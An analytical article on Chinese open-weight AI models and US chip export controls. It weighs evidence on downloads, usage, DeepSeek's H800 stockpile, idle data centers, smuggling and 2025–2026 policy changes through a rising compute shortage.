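Chinese open models made up about 41% of downloads over the past year, according to a Hugging Face report cited by Wang Lingyi (2026) in *别再问追没追上*. China's industry ministry puts total downloads at more than 10 billion, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Downloads are not a count of users, because a company's servers may fetch the same model thousands of times, and many people download a model and never run it again.

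Usage is better evidence. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens in one week of November 2026 and had ranked first for 29 weeks, according to People's Daily Online. That is about 17 trillion tokens a day, whereas Fireworks, a single American company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion a day by August, as Cloutier and colleagues reported. OpenRouter therefore covers a fairly small part of the market, and it probably attracts the developers who are most willing to switch between models.

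A more concrete example is AI Singapore, which develops models for Southeast Asian languages. It had built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, but in late 2025 it released one built on Qwen. This is the kind of quiet adoption Chen had in mind, by an organization free to choose between American and Chinese models.

American businesses have moved more slowly. Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, found that 6.1% of its customers who bought AI in July 2026 paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated, according to Fortune (2026). Ramp's figure leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines but includes users of American open models, so it could understate or overstate the use of Chinese models. In 2025 the investor Martin Casado put the chance that a start-up was using a Chinese open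 model at 80%, but this was his impression and did not cover established businesses.

Moonshot releases open weights because it doesn't have enough servers, a reason that Yang's 2024 newsletter didn't cover. It unveiled the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and within three days demand was so high that it stopped taking new subscribers. The company still planned to release the weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that open weights let a company with too few chips use the computing capacity that other firms have already built. Alibaba, by contrast, gives models away to fill its own servers.

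Chinese companies aren't unconditionally committed to openness, though. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen-3.7, then said on July 19 that Qwen-3.8 would be open. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* links the promise to a speech in which Xi Jinping had just praised openness. Moonshot's technicians told its author that their research team preferred open release, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. Reuters reported that the government had met with AI labs about restricting foreign access to their best models. If companies release weights because it is good for business, as Yang explained in 2024, they will stop when it isn't, and a model that costs far more to train is harder to give away.

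DeepSeek's position on funding has also changed. Chen had written that it had no plans to raise money, which was an important part of its image as a research lab that could ignore investors. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that in October 2026 DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent, the company behind WeChat. Chen's statement was reasonable when she made it. The new sum is more than 2,000 times the $5.6 million in the V3 report, so anyone who took that report to mean that frontier AI had become cheap should reconsider. Manus, which was part of Meta for a time, is independent again and has raised more than $500 million.

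The best open models are now only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On December 3, 2026, he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gave a slightly larger gap for Chinese models than Raschka gave for Kimi.

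Test scores can overstate a model's ability. In June, Wang judged Chinese models to be close on short tasks but one to two years behind on long, complicated programming jobs, where they tended to lose track of the task. Kimi K3 came out the next month, and by August Cloutier and colleagues considered it and GLM 5.3 good enough for many such jobs, so Wang's estimate already looks too pessimistic. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might widen to as much as nine months, partly because American companies are making it harder for rivals to train on their models' answers.

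## What did it say US chip export controls had done?

In January 2025, Chen wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How a top Chinese AI model overcame US sanctions* that early evidence showed the export controls were "not working as intended." She reported that they seemed to be backfiring by pushing start-ups like DeepSeek to use computing more efficiently, pool their resources and collaborate.

The reporter's evidence that the controls had made Chinese companies more efficient came mainly from two people. Zihan Wang, a former DeepSeek employee, told her that the company had reworked its training process to put less strain on its chips. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie said the controls had forced Chinese companies to get much more out of limited computing. As evidence that companies were pooling resources, she pointed to Alibaba's cloud business and the start-up 01.AI, which had just agreed to merge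 research teams, though a start-up might do that for many reasons unrelated to chips.

The claim that the controls had failed depends on what DeepSeek would have built with all the chips it wanted. Wang could describe what DeepSeek's engineers did, and Sheehan's judgment was well informed, but neither could know that. A chip shortage can make a company more efficient and still leave it further behind than it would have been with enough chips.

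Sheehan's own position shows that the two questions are separate. Four days after Chen's article, Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) discussed DeepSeek for Carnegie in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*. Sheehan again called DeepSeek's efficiency a likely "knock-on effect" of the controls. Asked whether the controls had stopped mattering, Sam Winter-Levy answered, "Almost certainly not." He argued that DeepSeek's success did not undermine the more realistic aim of slowing China's use of powerful AI across its economy and military.

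CSIS doubted even the first half of the argument. Every leading AI company was trying to get more from its computing, and High-Flyer had been obsessed with efficiency before the controls existed. China might have been ahead of the United States by then if it could have bought chips freely. Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so the chips China couldn't buy went to other customers, most of them American.

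Chen's causal claim has gained some support since. Yutong Zhang, the president of Moonshot, said in 2026 that her company couldn't simply add computing power, which "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency" (Fortune, 2026). Her account fits what DeepSeek's engineers did with the particular chips they had, although executives like to present a handicap as a strength.

### Half the speed of what?

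DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China. Citing Wang, Chen described DeepSeek's chips as capped at half the speed of Nvidia's top products. That is roughly right for the H800's fastest connection to neighboring GPUs, which carries 400 gigabytes a second, against 900 on the H100. But it is wrong for the chip as a whole, because the H800 calculates as fast as the H100 in the number formats that developers use to train language models.

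The slower links still matter a great deal because GPUs sit idle when data arrives late. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so developers spread it over many, and the GPUs constantly exchange results. V3 adds to this traffic because the small networks that handle a token may be on different machines.

DeepSeek's V3 report describes several ways around this. The company limited each token to networks on at most four machines and arranged the work so GPUs could calculate while data was in transit. It also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU for communication. CSIS cites the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who took such measures as strong evidence that DeepSeek really used H800s. The controls probably shaped these techniques, but that alone doesn't show that the controls made Chinese AI stronger.

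The H800 existed because of a mistake in the original rules. According to CSIS, the October 2022 controls covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and link speed. Nvidia could turn a finished A100 into a legal A800 by blowing tiny fuses to slow its links, and the H800 took only minor redesign. Officials had expected Nvidia to need years to design a replacement, and Chinese buyers to be left with the V100, a chip from 2017.

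Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't block the two chips until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the intervening year exceeded $9 billion, some of it for chips with little use in AI. The controls were not working as intended when DeepSeek got its H800s, largely because they still allowed the sale of very good chips. R1 is therefore weak evidence about whether the stricter rules that followed worked.

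### The stockpile and the shortage

Chen reported that DeepSeek had a head start because Liang had built up a large stock of A100 chips before the sanctions. The stock was over 10,000 according to 36Kr and at least 50,000 according to SemiAnalysis. Both figures are minimums, but the BBC article that UTS reposted combined them into a single range, which made 50,000 look like a maximum.

The two figures also cover different chips. CSIS reports that SemiAnalysis's 50,000 were from Nvidia's Hopper generation: about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a weaker model for China. In addition to these, SemiAnalysis counted 10,000 A100s. So the sources roughly agreed about the A100s, and Chen's article wrongly presented 50,000 as a competing estimate of the same stock.

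The mix of chips matters to the argument about sanctions. High-Flyer bought its A100s before the controls began, and DeepSeek could buy H800s legally for about a year. H100s could never be legally exported to China. If SemiAnalysis was right about the H100s, smuggling also explains some of DeepSeek's computing power, though not necessarily what it used for V3, which the company says it trained on 2,048 H800s. The BBC text also garbled the mix, describing 2,000 advanced chips plus thousands of lesser ones.

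Liang did not think the controls had helped. In July 2024 he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing to get the same results. He was talking about less efficient model design, training and data, which Chen's article correctly presented as a difficulty on top of the sanctions. CSIS instead treats the extra computing as the penalty for using H800s.

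After R1 made DeepSeek famous, the company had outages and stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought the company had more likely run out of computing capacity. Training a good model takes far less hardware than answering questions from hundreds of millions of people, so a chip shortage may hurt a company most after its model becomes popular.

Export controls also take time to have their full effect. Chips already in China keep working, and the gap widens only as American companies install newer generations that Chinese companies can't buy. Sheehan and Winter-Levy date the controls' first real effect to October 2023, just 15 months before R1. In her November 2025 exchange with Thornhill, Chen called chips China's biggest bottleneck. That is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of her January article, though it is compatible with the claim about efficiency.

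### The empty data centers

In March 2025 Chen reported that China had more AI data centers than it could use, which looked like the opposite problem. She spoke to contractors, project managers and an executive at a company that sells GPU servers. Her main named sources in the business were Xiao Li, a former real estate contractor who moved into AI infrastructure in 2023, and Fang Cunbao, a data center project manager in Beijing. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the RAND Corporation, gave an outside view.

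Chinese authorities had made AI infrastructure a priority after ChatGPT, and companies and local governments announced more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024. At least 150 were running by the end of 2024. Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr reported that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused.

Chen's explanation began with local officials, whose promotion depends on superiors who notice large projects that finish quickly. The collapse of the property market had left these officials looking for something new to build. Companies with no background in AI joined in, including an MSG maker and a textile firm. Fang said some of these companies wanted to justify an expansion or raise their share price.

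Fang and Chinese media described investors who had little interest in computing. Some obtained subsidized green electricity for a data center and resold it to the grid at a profit. Others used the land to qualify for state-backed loans and left the building unused. Fang told Chen that by late 2024 no sensible contractor or broker expected to make money from the computing itself.

Demand for computing then shifted from training to inference, because most Chinese companies found it cheaper to adapt an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's than to train their own. Many investors had expected these companies to train large models, and 144 had registered models with the CAC in 2024. Only about a tenth were still investing seriously in large-scale training, according to the Economic Observer, a Chinese newspaper.

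Training can happen anywhere with cheap power because no user is waiting for a response. Companies prefer to run inference close to their customers so that chatbots answer quickly, but many of the new data centers were in remote parts of western and central China. A new one in Zhengzhou struggled to find clients even though it was giving local companies vouchers for free computing.

As the market fell, the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s dropped from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000 by March 2025. Over a 30-day month, that is a fall from about 31 yuan per GPU-hour to 13. At the 2025 exchange rate, 13 yuan was around $1.80, close to the $2 that DeepSeek had assumed in its estimate for V3.

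Anyone who had bought chips at peak prices would struggle to recover the money. Chen reported that a single H100 had sold for up to 200,000 yuan on the black market, or 1.6 million for eight. With a tenant every month, the owner would have recovered the 1.6 million in about nine months at the old rent and about 21 at the new one, not counting electricity or the rest of the server. Fang said some owners left their data centers off because income from a few customers wouldn't cover the running costs.

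Li found it paradoxical that China paid some of the world's highest prices for Nvidia chips but charged some of the lowest rents for computing power. But computing power isn't all interchangeable. Training a large model takes thousands of matching GPUs with fast links in one building, and a hundred small centers in different provinces can't replace them. Older or weaker chips don't help much either, especially if the customer's software was written for Nvidia chips and the center uses another brand.

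### How the 80% traveled

Other outlets soon repeated the figure of up to 80% unused capacity, with varying care. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) kept the "up to" and the credit to Chinese news outlets. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* gave 80% "per the MIT Technology Review." Xataka On's *The AI Infrastructure Boom Is Starting to Crack* changed the figure to "over half," also crediting the magazine. The subheading of TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* stated a flat 80%.

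A reader who found all four might think several publications had confirmed the number, when every one of them was repeating Chen, who was repeating Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. "Up to 80%" could also describe the worst regions or the highest of several estimates, so it shouldn't become a national average. There is separate evidence that the problem was real. China's planning agency wanted at least 60% of data centers to be in operation by year's end, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*

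That essay compared the idle centers to the "dark fiber" of the dot-com boom, the unused cables that later carried the traffic of Google and Netflix. The comparison is a bit too favorable, because GPUs lose value much faster than cables do.

### US chip policy since 2025

Washington has both loosened and tightened the controls since Chen's article. The table gives the main steps, with the two earlier rounds for comparison.

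| Date | US action | Effect on Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls | No A100 or H100, but the A800 and H800 stay legal |
| October 2023 | Lower limits | No A800 or H800 |
| April to August 2025 | License requirement for the H20, then a deal to allow sales | The H20 is blocked for several months |
| May 2025 | End of enforcement for the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Their units abroad find it easier to get chips |
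| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Approved buyers can get a chip better than the H100 |
| May 2026 | Guidance on foreign units | Units abroad need licenses too |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Renting large amounts of computing abroad gets harder |

The biggest concession came in January 2026. President Trump had announced in December that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 chip, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security carried this out in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, officials had by default refused licenses for such sales.

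BIS later approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. These figures count licensed chips, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) noted that the entries were marked "Approved, not shipped." In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had told Congress that very few H200s had gone to China, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

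The Chinese government was also an obstacle. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, then reportedly stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

Smuggling has probably supplied far more top chips than these licenses have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. The range is wide because the best-hidden shipments leave no record, but indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

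Chinese companies could also get chips through their foreign subsidiaries, and this became easier after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites one industry source who thought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips might have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad this way. BIS then issued guidance saying that these companies had needed licenses all along. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* traces that requirement to November 2023.

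Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. A company can send its data to a center in Malaysia, train a model there on Nvidia's newest chips, and bring the model home without importing any chips. Such arrangements supply about a quarter of China's AI computing, according to Institute for Progress research cited in *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion piece first published in Fortune.

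BIS (2026) announced a rule against this on November 15, effective November 19. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance," which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with.

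An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which each score the same, would be almost three times the limit. The rule would apply to a rented cluster big enough to train V3 in two months, but not to smaller customers. It counts linked data centers together, so an operator couldn't avoid it just by splitting a cluster between two sites.

The rule also requires licenses to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies. Data centers that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule regulates the supply of hardware but does not cover renting the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would cover renting, passed the House 369 to 22 in January 2026 and was still pending in the Senate in early December.

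Nvidia had already begun to limit rentals by setting its cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese business, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026), while the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips reached $2.8 million. The Justice Department is criminally investigating whether chips bought by Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, ended up in China.

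### From idle chips to a shortage

The market that Chen described in March 2025 has changed greatly since. Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions on July 19, 2026, saying that requests over the previous 48 hours had nearly exhausted its computing clusters, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026). The company reserved its capacity for existing subscribers and planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it found more capacity.

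One popular launch doesn't prove that China is short of advanced computing power, but there are other signs that it is. Amanda Liang (2026) reported in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, for the trade publication Digitimes, that advanced computing is scarce because Chinese companies now run AI agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots do. She also found that some weaker capacity was still underused because of incompatible software and poor matching of customers with suppliers.

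Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* quoted Zheng Zheng, who manages a computing and network company in Shanghai, as saying at an industry meeting there in November that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time." It also quoted Xie Rendong of Tencent's cloud business, who said demand was growing three times as fast as supply, though he has reason to stress the shortage because he sells computing.

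SemiAnalysis's *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. It found high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity, and called it "lazy" to assume that China's centers are simply empty. Vacancy here means unrented space and power, so a half-empty building may not contain any idle GPUs.

Chinese chipmakers can't fill the gap soon. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, even under very generous assumptions about Huawei's production, it would make only about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

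Rents have also risen again. An H100 server in the region around Beijing cost 65,000 yuan a month in June 2026 and 96,000 in November, according to CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), a market report that favors the shares of rental companies. For a standard server with eight GPUs, that is a rise from about 11 to 17 yuan per GPU-hour. The four-year-old H100 rented for more in November than in March 2025, but for only about half its price at the height of the boom.
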